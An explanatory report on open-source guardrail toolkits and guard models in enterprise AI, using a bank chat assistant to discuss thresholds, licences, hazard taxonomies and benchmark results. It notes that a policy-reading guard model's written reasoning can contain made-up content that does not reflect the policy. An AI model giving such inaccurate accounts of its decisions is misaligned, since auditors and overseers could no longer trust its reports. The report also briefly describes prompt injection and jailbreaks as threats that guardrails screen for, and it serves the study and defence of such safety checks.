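# Open-source guardrail libraries as de facto safety standards in enterprise AI

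## What guardrail libraries are and what makes something a standard

In AI engineering, a guardrail is a check that runs while a system is in use and can block, change or flag an input, output or action. A guardrail library is reusable software for adding such checks to an application. Companies use these libraries when they build a product on a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) that they did not train. Several of the best-known libraries are free to download, including one from the chipmaker NVIDIA and one from the start-up Guardrails AI.

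A company that installs such a library also gets another company's decisions about where to check and what to check for. If enough companies accept those decisions, and auditors, buyers, insurers and courts come to expect them, those decisions become a safety standard, even though no legislature or standards body adopted them. Whether this has happened depends partly on which tools people mean by "guardrails", and a good deal on what they mean by "standard".

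### One request to a bank's assistant

For example, a bank might buy access to a language model from an outside supplier and use it to run a chat assistant in its app. A customer types in a full card number, complains that a hotel charged the card twice, asks how to dispute the charge, and asks the assistant to freeze the card. The bank's developers have placed NVIDIA's library, NeMo Guardrails, between the app and the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes the stages such a message goes through. NVIDIA calls the checks at each stage "rails".

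The input check comes first. It can alter the message or block it from reaching the model. Here it finds the card number and replaces it with a placeholder. LLM Guard, another free toolkit, does this with a "vault" that stores the placeholder alongside the real number so that a later step can restore the number in the reply (Cankurt, *LLM Guard*). The input check can also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to drop its restrictions, and for subjects that the bank does not want its assistant to discuss.

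The model doesn't know this bank's dispute rules, so the application searches the bank's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval check can drop or edit a passage before it reaches the prompt. This matters because a document can contain instructions planted for the model, an attack called prompt injection.

Next the model drafts an answer, unless the bank has scripted one. NeMo's dialog rails can match a message to a known kind of request and return fixed wording without calling the model, which a bank might well prefer when a customer reports fraud.

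Freezing the card is different because it changes something in the bank's systems. The model can't do this directly. It can only output the name of a function and the details the function needs, which engineers call a tool call. An execution rail can inspect both the call and its result. Here, the obvious check is whether the card belongs to the logged-in customer.

The output check then examines the draft reply. It can compare the draft with the retrieved passages, remove personal data, or block the reply entirely. In NVIDIA's sequence this check runs after the tool call, so blocking the reply does not unfreeze the card the assistant has already frozen. A bank that used only output checks would have no protection against unwanted tool calls.

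Finally, the system writes a log entry. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 of the library describe new logging, tracing and metrics for its faster engine for input and output checks. In *Safety Guardrails*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, such records are the main point because logs of blocked content and figures on wrong decisions support a company's claims about the safety of a system in use. The bank's compliance staff may care more about the log than the blocking, since an auditor can read the log months later.

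Each of these checks runs only if someone turns it on. According to NVIDIA, the library essentially forwards requests to the model when no rails are configured. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common kinds, so many installations probably check neither retrieved documents nor tool calls. Companies also have a reason to leave checks off. According to the Turing guide, they add 50 to 200 milliseconds of delay, and they raise infrastructure costs by 20 to 50% if guard models run alongside the main one. An auditor who is told "we use NeMo Guardrails" therefore learns very little without seeing the configuration file.

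### Toolkits and guard models

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that runs checks in an order and under conditions that developers specify, partly in Colang, the toolkit's own small language. With Guardrails AI's toolkit, developers pick "validators" from a catalogue and combine them into a guard around the model, according to the project's own description in *guardrails-ai*. Each validator tests for one kind of problem, such as a competitor's name or a toxic sentence. LLM Guard offered 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs. One toolkit can also call another. Guardrails AI (2025) describes a NeMo configuration that calls a Guardrails AI validator to find phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers.

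A guard model, by contrast, does some of the judging. It is trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards or a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, takes in a conversation and a list of 14 hazard categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the model outputs only the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" and the codes of the categories involved. The model can't block anything itself, so other code, often a toolkit, has to act on the label.

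Category S6 on that list is specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, and a bank whose customers ask about mortgages would probably have to do so. The bank would also have to decide where to apply the model. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking inputs catches problems before the main model responds, while checking outputs gives the main model a chance to handle a bad question well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more but also caused more refusals. Meta recommends the model as a baseline for generic uses, and a more elaborate system where it is important to catch hazards that require up-to-date facts to assess, such as defamation. Meta offers a separate detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for attacks on the model itself.

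IBM's Granite Guardian, another guard model, checks inputs and outputs against preset criteria or ones that the user writes. One preset checks tool calls for hallucinations, or invented content. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. It covers 119 languages and dialects, and one version labels text as the main model generates it.

Safety training and cloud companies' filters are also often called guardrails. In safety training, a developer adjusts the main model until it tends to refuse harmful requests, and the bank, as a customer, gets whatever the supplier produced. The Turing guide describes guardrails as a layer that catches what slips past this training. Cloud filters, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and the guardrails in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, do much the same job as a library, but the provider runs them. *Guardrails*,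 in Agentic Software Engineering's online handbook for developers, notes that customers cannot influence the protections that model providers build in, but recommends using them anyway. It also tells developers not to rely on AI guardrails of any kind, and to put their own security measures before and after each call to the model.

Free and commercial products also overlap. NVIDIA offers its library both as source code and as a packaged service with enterprise support. Cankurt's *Guardrails AI* describes a free core with a paid hosted version, Guardrails Pro.

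### Licences

Anyone may use, change and share open-source software. An open-weight model is available for anyone to download, but its licence may restrict what they do with it. The three toolkits are open-source. Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are open-weight models. The first two have an ordinary open-source licence, and Meta releases Llama Guard under its own terms.

| Tool | Maker | Type | Licence | Recent release |
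|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Toolkit | Apache 2.0 | 0.22.0 |
| Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Toolkit | Apache 2.0 | 0.10.2, June 2026 |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | Toolkit | MIT | 0.3.16, May 2025; now unmaintained |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Guard model | Llama 4 Community License | April 2025 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | IBM | Guard model | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Guard model | Apache 2.0 | 2025 |

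The release details for Guardrails AI and Granite Guardian come from DEV.co's *guardrails* and IBM (2026) respectively.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are short, permissive licences that corporate lawyers know well. Meta's terms take longer to review. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) lists the model under the Llama 4 Community License. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires licensees to include a notice in copies they redistribute and to follow a separate use policy. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must also ask Meta for permission. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of AI models' openness, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise this licence.

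If the bank is based in Frankfurt, it has a bigger problem, because Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence's basic rights to any multimodal Llama 4 model (one that handles images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union. The policy does not mention Llama Guard 4 by name, but Meta calls it "natively multimodal" and made it by cutting down a Llama 4 model, so a cautious lawyer would probably tell the bank not to download it. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains such a model, so the bank might still be able to use a service that another company runs. Meta's stated reason for the restriction, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, was "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU AI Act. European banks may have no right to run Llama Guard 4 themselves, which makes it a poor candidate for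 their industry norm.

An open-source licence lets people use the code but doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain it. For example, Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* recounts that LLM Guard's code became read-only on 9 July 2026, after the security company Palo Alto Networks bought its maker. The package still installs, but its makers will no longer fix security flaws or retrain its detectors for new attacks. Because the licence allows it, outsiders have published a maintained copy, *llm guardrails maintained*, but a bank would have to find that copy and then decide whether to trust the people behind it.

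### Four meanings of "standard"

People in this field use the word "standard" for at least four things, and vendors have an interest in running them together.

The law binds the bank whether or not it agrees. The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A bank that builds its own assistant can be both. Laws like this mostly require a result and leave open the method, which the other kinds of standard supply.

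A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but it offers companies a presumption of conformity: once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, authorities assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286, on quality management, is a document of this type. A software library cannot gain this status through widespread use.

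There are also private certification schemes, in which an outside auditor checks an organisation against a published list and issues a certificate. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. IBM announced that its Granite 4.0 language models were the first open models with this certification. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, the audit examined the company's practices in training, testing and data governance. An audit of those practices does not measure how many harmful messages a guard model catches in a bank's chat window. IBM hopes the certificate will make companies more comfortable with open-source models, which seems reasonable. IBM also advertises its Granite 4.1 guard models as "Built for enterprise compliance", a marketing claim with no certificate to support it.

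A de facto standard is a product or practice, such as the QWERTY keyboard, that people treat as the norm because many others use it, without any formal decision. Makers of guardrail libraries have said openly that they want this position. In Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, one of the library's creators said the aim was to become "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit". Guardrails AI promotes its integration with NVIDIA's library as a "robust foundation for standardized safety practices" that makes it easier to conform to the EU AI Act. These companies have something to sell, and much of the testimony that a library has already succeeded also comes from vendors. Ben, who calls LLM Guard the "default" choice, writes for Grepture, which wants LLM Guard's former users as customers. If LLM Guard was the default, it shows a weakness of de facto standards. A standards body has a procedure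 for revising or withdrawing what it publishes, but LLM Guard stayed up to date only as long as its owner was willing to pay for the work.

### Tests for a de facto standard

A guardrail library becomes a safety standard only when people who did not choose it, such as auditors or judges, treat its use as a sign that a company took enough care. A library can be widely used without having that status, since programmers may pick one like NeMo Guardrails because it installs with one command. Even NVIDIA, which develops NeMo Guardrails, warns that the built-in guardrails may not suit a given production use and leaves developers to make sure the guardrails meet their industry's requirements.

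Either a practice or a specific product can become standard. If the bank has to state on a supplier questionnaire whether it filters inputs and outputs, the norm is the practice of filtering, and the bank could meet it with Amazon's filter or its own code. If the questionnaire calls for NeMo Guardrails, the norm is that product. It is easy to mistake evidence that the practice is standard for evidence that the product is. With this distinction in mind, four tests apply.

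1. Wide use. The measure that counts is the share of companies running the library in live systems with the relevant checks switched on. Downloads and GitHub stars are weak substitutes, because they also count students, automated builds and abandoned experiments.

2. Inclusion in checklists. Auditors work from lists of controls, meaning specific safeguards that an organisation must show it has in place. A library passes if the lists name it, and passes only in part if they describe a function that it happens to perform.

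3. Demand from buyers or insurers. Here somebody makes the tool a condition of a contract or a policy, or charges more without it. The bank would then install it even if its own engineers preferred something else.

4. Acceptance by courts or regulators as evidence of adequacy. This is the hardest test to pass and the one with the most serious consequences. It also comes in degrees. A court might accept the bank's guardrail logs as one fact in its favour, might treat a missing guardrail as a sign of carelessness, or might find that a commonly used library, set up in the common way, was enough to meet the standard of care, the level of caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. Only the last of these would let the bank stop at installing the library.

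## How a guardrail decides what to block

A bank that installs a guardrail library must still decide what counts as a problem and how likely a problem must be before the software acts. Most guardrails turn a message into a score or a label, and act when the score passes a cut-off called the threshold. The score can come from a fixed rule, from a guard model with a set list of harms, or from a newer kind of model that reads a policy the bank has written. This choice strongly affects how many of the tool maker's judgements the bank inherits.

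### Rules and patterns

The card number in the customer's message is easy to detect because card numbers have a known format. Presidio, a free personal-data detector from Microsoft, takes the text, its language and, optionally, a list of data types to look for. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* describes the steps in order. Separate recognisers for card numbers, phone numbers and other data types search the text and give each match a confidence score. Nearby words can then raise a score, so sixteen digits after the word "card" can score higher than sixteen digits alone. Presidio then removes duplicates, drops matches that score below the threshold, and finally exempts anything on an allow-list, such as the bank's own phone number. It returns a list of the remaining matches, which other code can mask.

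A card recogniser can check a number's length and also its last digit, which must satisfy the Luhn formula. Starting with the second-to-last digit and moving left, the recogniser doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10. About one random string of digits in ten passes, so the test rejects most order numbers and reference codes.

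A checksum test rejects a real card number if one digit is mistyped. PDF Tools' *Pattern recognizers*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes two modes for handling numbers that fail the test. Strict mode, the default, stops treating the number as a possible card number. Relaxed mode keeps it as a candidate but lowers its score by 0.30, and nearby words may raise the score back above the threshold. In strict mode, a bank customer who mistypes one digit would still send the other fifteen to the bank's model supplier.

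Some patterns are much vaguer. Microsoft warns that any nine digits could be a driving licence number, and advises companies to raise the threshold or remove recognisers for data they never handle. PDF Tools deliberately scores some ambiguous patterns below its own default threshold. According to its *Entity types*, four digits might be a time, a year or a PIN, so the pattern for military time counts only when the surrounding words support it.

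The developer therefore has to choose the languages, the data types, the threshold and the allow-list. By default, Presidio uses English, looks for every data type it supports and sets the threshold to 0, which keeps every match. Companies that build Presidio into their own products can replace those defaults. CodeRabbit, which runs it on code changes, generates a file with a threshold of 0.35 and four data types: credit cards, US social security numbers, cryptocurrency details and phone numbers. CodeRabbit also supports IBANs, the account numbers that European banks use, but leaves them off this default list, so a bank that accepted the default would miss them.

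Microsoft's *Presidio* warns that the tool is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information and recommends additional protections. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy whose teams have used the tool in companies with strict data-sharing controls, also notes that it isn't foolproof.

Rules work best when a question has an exact answer. A database lookup can establish whether a card belongs to the logged-in customer, and using a guard model instead would only make the check less reliable. But pattern-matching rules can't distinguish a customer reporting a scam from one planning it, since both may use the same words.

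### Guard models with a fixed list

Some guardrails use trained classifiers to decide what to block. The simplest classifiers check for a single problem. LLM Guard's toxicity check passes the text to a small model and flags it if the toxicity score exceeds 0.5, according to Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*. Its check for planted instructions uses a model that labels text as either injection or no injection, according to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*.

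Llama Guard checks for many hazards at once. Its input is a single prompt containing the task, the list of hazard categories and the conversation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave out the assistant's reply when checking a customer's message, and to include the customer's message as context when checking a reply. In both cases, the model classifies only the last message.

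Each "safe" or "unsafe" verdict comes from a probability. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for the previous version, explains that developers can use the first token's probability as an "unsafe" score and apply a threshold to it. Developers who read only the printed word normally get the more likely verdict, which is equivalent to using a threshold of about 0.5.

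The developer also decides which messages to check, which categories to include and what happens after an "unsafe" verdict. The bank might refuse the request, pass the customer to a person or only write a log entry.

How far a developer can change the categories is less clear. Meta invites developers to rewrite the descriptions, but *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard 4 among the models not designed for a change of policy at the time of use. Both can be right, because new wording changes the prompt but not the trained model. Meta's model card, which NVIDIA's catalogue entry reproduces, omits comparisons with competitors' models on the grounds that they typically don't follow the policy Meta used to train its own. A bank that rewrites a category should test the result on its own messages before relying on it.

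### Where the list came from

Thirteen of Llama Guard's fourteen categories come from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics that began by measuring how fast computers run AI. MLCommons intended the categories for a benchmark that sends risky prompts to general-purpose chatbots and counts the bad replies.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a small group of its authors drafted the taxonomy over ten weeks, with comments from weekly working-group meetings. They interviewed 12 civil-society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. They prioritised harms that are illegal almost everywhere, or that pose heightened risks to society (such as election misinformation) or to individuals (such as leaks of private information). The resulting taxonomy had thirteen categories, and the 2024 benchmark tested seven. MLCommons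 postponed the other six, including specialised advice and privacy, which are probably the two that matter most to a bank.

Meta adopted all thirteen MLCommons categories for Llama Guard 3 and added a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for models that run code. It kept the same fourteen for Llama Guard 4. The list then spread to other developers' software. Mozilla.ai's free library any-guardrail includes it in every call to Llama Guard 3, and the library's page *Llama Guard* credits all fourteen categories to MLCommons, including the one Meta added.

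MLCommons has since revised its list. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0, which has twelve categories and includes elections under specialised advice. Meta took its specialised advice category from MLCommons, but it defines any reply that contains specialised financial advice as unsafe, whereas AILuminate accepts such a reply if it includes a disclaimer. If the bank's assistant tells a customer to pay down the mortgage before saving, and adds that a qualified adviser should confirm this, the reply breaks Meta's rule but satisfies AILuminate's.

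AILuminate also treats specialised advice as a "contextual" hazard, which companies can switch off if it doesn't suit their product. A bank whose assistant is meant to discuss money might well switch it off, and would then have no category for financial advice.

Other makers use different lists. *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, from NVIDIA, describes a guard model with 23 categories, and Calvi and colleagues drew on 11 existing taxonomies for part of their training data. Still, the MLCommons list has a better claim to be a shared standard than any one library, because companies get it through any toolkit that calls Llama Guard. MLCommons wants that role. Ghosh and colleagues name an international standard for a set of hazards as an objective, though they acknowledge that they held no public comment period and wrote their guidelines in line with US cultural norms.

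### What the list leaves out

The 2024 MLCommons paper warns that a good result in general chat may not hold for financial advice or customer service, which make up most of the bank assistant's work. The table applies the two lists to things that could go wrong in that work.

| What the assistant might do | Llama Guard 4 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to launder money | Covered (non-violent crimes) | Covered |
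| Reveal another customer's account number | Covered (privacy) | Covered |
| Recommend an investment, with a disclaimer | Covered (specialised advice) | Acceptable |
| Politely give the wrong deadline for a dispute | No category for such errors | Accuracy not judged |
| Offer women worse loans than men | Not covered | Not covered |
| Freeze the wrong customer's card | Not covered | Not covered |

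Both lists have a category for hate, but it concerns text that demeans people, which a polite loan rejection does not do. EU law treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, but detecting unfair lending requires comparing decisions across many applicants, and a guardrail that reads one conversation at a time can't do that. Ghosh and colleagues state that their benchmark does not cover bias. A group supported by MLCommons is working on a test that also needs more than one conversation, because it measures the difference in tone between replies to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender.

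Wrong but polite advice gets through for a different reason. Under AILuminate's guidelines, human annotators check whether advice carries a disclaimer, regardless of whether it appears to be true. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since annotators can't be expected to know tax law in every country, but it means that a confident error with a disclaimer counts as acceptable. The 2024 taxonomy's non-violent crimes category also excludes anything that ordinarily leads only to civil penalties, such as breach of contract. That probably covers most of what customers could sue a bank over, such as a wrong fee or a broken promise. Comparing the draft reply with the bank's documents would catch some of these errors, but the developer has to add that check separately.

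The hazard lists cover very little of what AI agents do when they carry out tasks through tool calls. Llama Guard's fourteenth category covers attacks on code interpreters, such as overloading a server or escaping the isolated environment where the code runs. An instruction to freeze a particular payment card is harmless as text, but whether it is the right card depends on who has logged in, which no hazard category covers.

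The taxonomy was made for testing chatbots, and none of this makes it bad for that purpose. Ghosh and colleagues state that it classifies content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A company makes a mistake when it treats the taxonomy as a complete list of what its own product could do wrong.

### Models that read a written policy

A company can also write the rules itself and give them to a model along with the text. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories is "correct", because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

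OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that judge text against a written policy. The model first reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes three levels of reasoning effort that developers can choose from. The any-guardrail library adds a short instruction so that the reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", which other software can read, according to its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*.

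The written reasoning will appeal to a bank that has to explain its decisions, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in question. An auditor shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model blocked a message.

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these models. Checking a text against several policies at once is also hard. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger model got every label right for only 46.3% of texts. The models can also be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what a similar internal model should check, and sometimes runs that check in the background while the user carries on. A delayed verdict may be acceptable for a chat reply but could come too late to stop a money transfer.

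Shieldstral, a smaller open-weight model from the French company Mistral, skips the written reasoning. It takes an instruction that gives the context and strictness, one yes-or-no question, and the content. In an example from Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the instruction describes a regulated financial platform, and the question is whether the content gives specific investment advice. The content tells a customer to put all their savings into Bitcoin, and the model gives a score of 0.972.

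The score comes from the raw values, z, that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" as its next word:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The score is 0.5 when the two values are equal and approaches 1 as the value for "yes" grows relative to the other. By default, the software flags anything that scores above 0.5.

The score depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Mistral's example, a message that calls someone an idiot and warns that they will get what's coming to them scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech. Calvi and colleagues trained the model to make such distinctions by pairing the same text with a question that fits and another that nearly fits, such as one about a neighbouring category of harm. They also used strict instructions for jailbreak data and lenient ones for data on response quality. A developer can therefore adjust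 strictness by changing either the score threshold or the wording.

A policy can cover things that the MLCommons list omits. The bank could ask whether a reply promises a refund or, if the prompt includes the bank's rules, whether it gives a deadline that differs from them. The bank still couldn't detect unfair lending from a single conversation.

These models also standardize much less. Two banks that both run Shieldstral may block entirely different things, so an auditor would learn even less from the tool's name than with Llama Guard. The auditor would need to read the bank's policy, and the bank would need someone who can write a good one.

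### What a default threshold assumes

Default thresholds vary. LLM Guard's toxicity check and Shieldstral both use 0.5, while the monitoring company Coralogix uses 0.7 for its prompt-injection check, according to its *Prebuilt policies*. These numbers don't show which tool is stricter, because a score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Within one tool, however, the threshold can change the outcome. In a Mistral test, a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, on an imagined educational platform for children, scored 0.531. The default threshold of 0.5 flags the request, but a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

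A threshold also implies a view about costs. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really does mean a 70% chance that the message is harmful. Blocking is then worthwhile when the chance of harm times the cost of a miss exceeds the chance of no harm times the cost of a wrongful block. The break-even point is:

threshold = cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a miss)

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad. A threshold of 0.3 implies that a miss is a little over twice as bad as a wrongful block, and the reverse is true at 0.7. If the bank thinks that leaking a card number is 99 times as bad as masking a harmless number, its threshold for that check should be 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is unlikely to match the bank's view of every kind of mistake.

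The right setting also depends on how the guardrail is used. Ghosh and colleagues designed the automatic judge in their benchmark to miss as few bad replies as possible, and accepted a high rate of false alarms. A false alarm in a benchmark lowers a chatbot's score somewhat, but at the bank it could leave someone unable to report a stolen card.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

False alarms are a bigger problem than the rates suggest, because most customers ask harmless questions. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. If π is the share of all requests that are harmful, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

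precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the number of harmful requests the guardrail catches, and the denominator is that number plus the harmless requests it flags by mistake. Suppose the bank's assistant receives one million requests, 1,000 of them (0.1%) harmful, and the bank can choose between two settings.

| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
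| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 29% |

Suppose a guardrail screens one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about eleven of every twelve flagged requests will be harmless. At two minutes per flag, staff would take 363 hours to review them all. With a looser setting that produced about 2,800 flags, review would take about 93 hours.

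The looser setting lets through twice as many harmful requests as the stricter one. Moving to the stricter setting stops 100 more harmful requests but wrongly flags 7,992 more harmless ones, or about 80 for each additional harmful one it stops. That is much easier to justify when a flag only masks a number, which does little harm if the number is harmless, than when it keeps a customer from getting help with a suspicious payment.

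Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the stricter setting's precision would be about 48%. A toolmaker therefore can't promise a bank a specific precision without knowing the bank's traffic. Meta's own English-language test of Llama Guard 4 found a detection rate of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11%, which would give a precision of about 0.6% if 0.1% of requests were harmful. Ordinary banking questions are probably easier to recognize as harmless than Meta's test items, so the bank's actual precision should be higher, but the bank would have to measure it.

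### Who chooses

The tools differ in who can change a threshold, according to their documentation. In Presidio, the threshold is a parameter in the code, so a developer decides whether to change it. In CalypsoAI's commercial product, a "Super Administrator" can change thresholds for the whole organisation, and group administrators can change them for their teams. The choice is more than a technical matter because a bad setting mostly harms customers and the staff who handle fraud and complaints.

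Choosing between 100 and 200 missed requests means deciding how much risk to accept. At a bank, that decision belongs with the people who already set limits on fraud losses, and the developers' job is to give them the figures. To get the detection and false-positive rates in the table, someone has to label a sample of the bank's own messages by hand. Otherwise, the bank ends up with a threshold chosen by a toolmaker who has never seen its traffic. Even a bank that has labeled its messages can lose control of the decision later, because a developer could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 with a one-line change to stop complaints about blocked questions, without anyone counting the extra harmful requests that get through.

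## How well guardrails perform in tests

A bank that hasn't labelled its own messages has to rely on somebody else's test, and published tests give very different results. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, reports that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. A guardrail could therefore become the normal choice in an industry without meeting any agreed level of performance.

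### Three broad comparisons

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 English prompts, about 55% of them unsafe. All three work at Domyn, an AI company that made none of the models. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate, 84%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 33%, and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models caught 25%. The precision figures imply that Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless prompts, against 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. (A chart in the same paper implies more false alarms for most of the models, including 27% for Llama Guard 4, so these rates are rough.)

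Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, got a very different ranking. The team, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and replies that four language models produced in response. Three other language models voted on whether each text was safe. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

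F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect F1 score is 1, or 100 as a percentage. The same gpt-oss-safeguard model came thirteenth of 14 in the Domyn test and sixth of 18 on prompts in this one, with an F1 of 87. The top scorer on prompts, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones.

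*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud filters, on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields. Most of the researchers are academics, though some also work for Virtue AI, an AI security company. They extracted rules from over 150 official policies, then had language models write examples that broke each rule and harmless examples on the same subjects. On finance, a 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% of the unsafe examples, the highest rate. LLM Guard caught 76%, but it used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, so that result may reflect GPT-4o more than the toolkit. Amazon's filter caught 53% and Microsoft's caught almost none. If half the finance examples are safe, as the pairing suggests, the scores imply that Granite Guardian wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the safe examples and Llama Guard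 4 roughly 47%.

The table also includes two other open guard models, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's ShieldGemma.

| Guard model | Harsh and colleagues: detection rate | Harsh and colleagues: implied false-positive rate | Wu and colleagues: F1 on prompts | Kang and colleagues: detection rate in finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 88 | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 86 | 77% |
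| Granite Guardian | 69% (8B) | 25% (8B) | – | 86% (3B) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 49 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 67 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 87 | – |

F1 scores can mislead because they depend on how much of the test material is harmful. In the Domyn test, a program that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 71, higher than eight of the 14 models. A bank where one request in a thousand is harmful couldn't use such a program, because it would also flag the 999 harmless ones.

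### Labels and policies

Some of the disagreement comes from how the testers scored the models' labels. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's detection rate would have fallen from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth, but its implied false-positive rate would also have fallen, from 46% to 7%. A bank that installs Qwen3Guard has to make the same choice, and it probably matters more than the choice between Qwen3Guard and a rival.

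Results also depend on how the test prompts were labeled. About 85% of the Domyn prompts come from a collection that uses an automatic toxicity score to decide what counts as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts in the test but only 12% of the profane ones. Meta's list of hazards has no category for profanity, so Llama Guard 4 was mostly following its own policy when it let profane prompts through. NVIDIA's safety model, which has a profanity category, caught 85% of them. Differences like this may help explain why Llama Guard 4's detection rate was only about half the 69% that Meta measured.

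Testers must supply the policy that gpt-oss-safeguard applies, so any published score for a model of this kind partly reflects the tester's policy. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy with an exemption for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and used it unchanged on all its data. A tester who left out the exemption might get more detections and more false alarms from the same model.

A company's policy can also contradict what a guard model learned in training. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a test with bans on financial and tax advice, which a general-purpose guard model might classify as harmless. To apply the bans, the model has to override that training.

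### Results in finance

The test closest to the bank's problem comes from Bloomberg. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 10,400 messages and 7,340 replies from exercises in which people probed financial question-answering systems for weaknesses. Trained annotators labelled them using a list of finance-specific risks. With its default settings, Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of the problem messages and 12% of the problem replies. On a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions, it wrongly flagged one.

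The team then added the missing financial risks to each model's prompt, as Meta invites developers to do. This barely helped Llama Guard 3. Its detection rate on messages rose to 23%, but its false-positive rate on the business questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. ShieldGemma's detection rate rose from 10% to 35%, but it then wrongly flagged 33% of the business questions. Almost every set-up missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks large American companies. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had fixed the models' definition of harm too firmly for a new prompt to change it.

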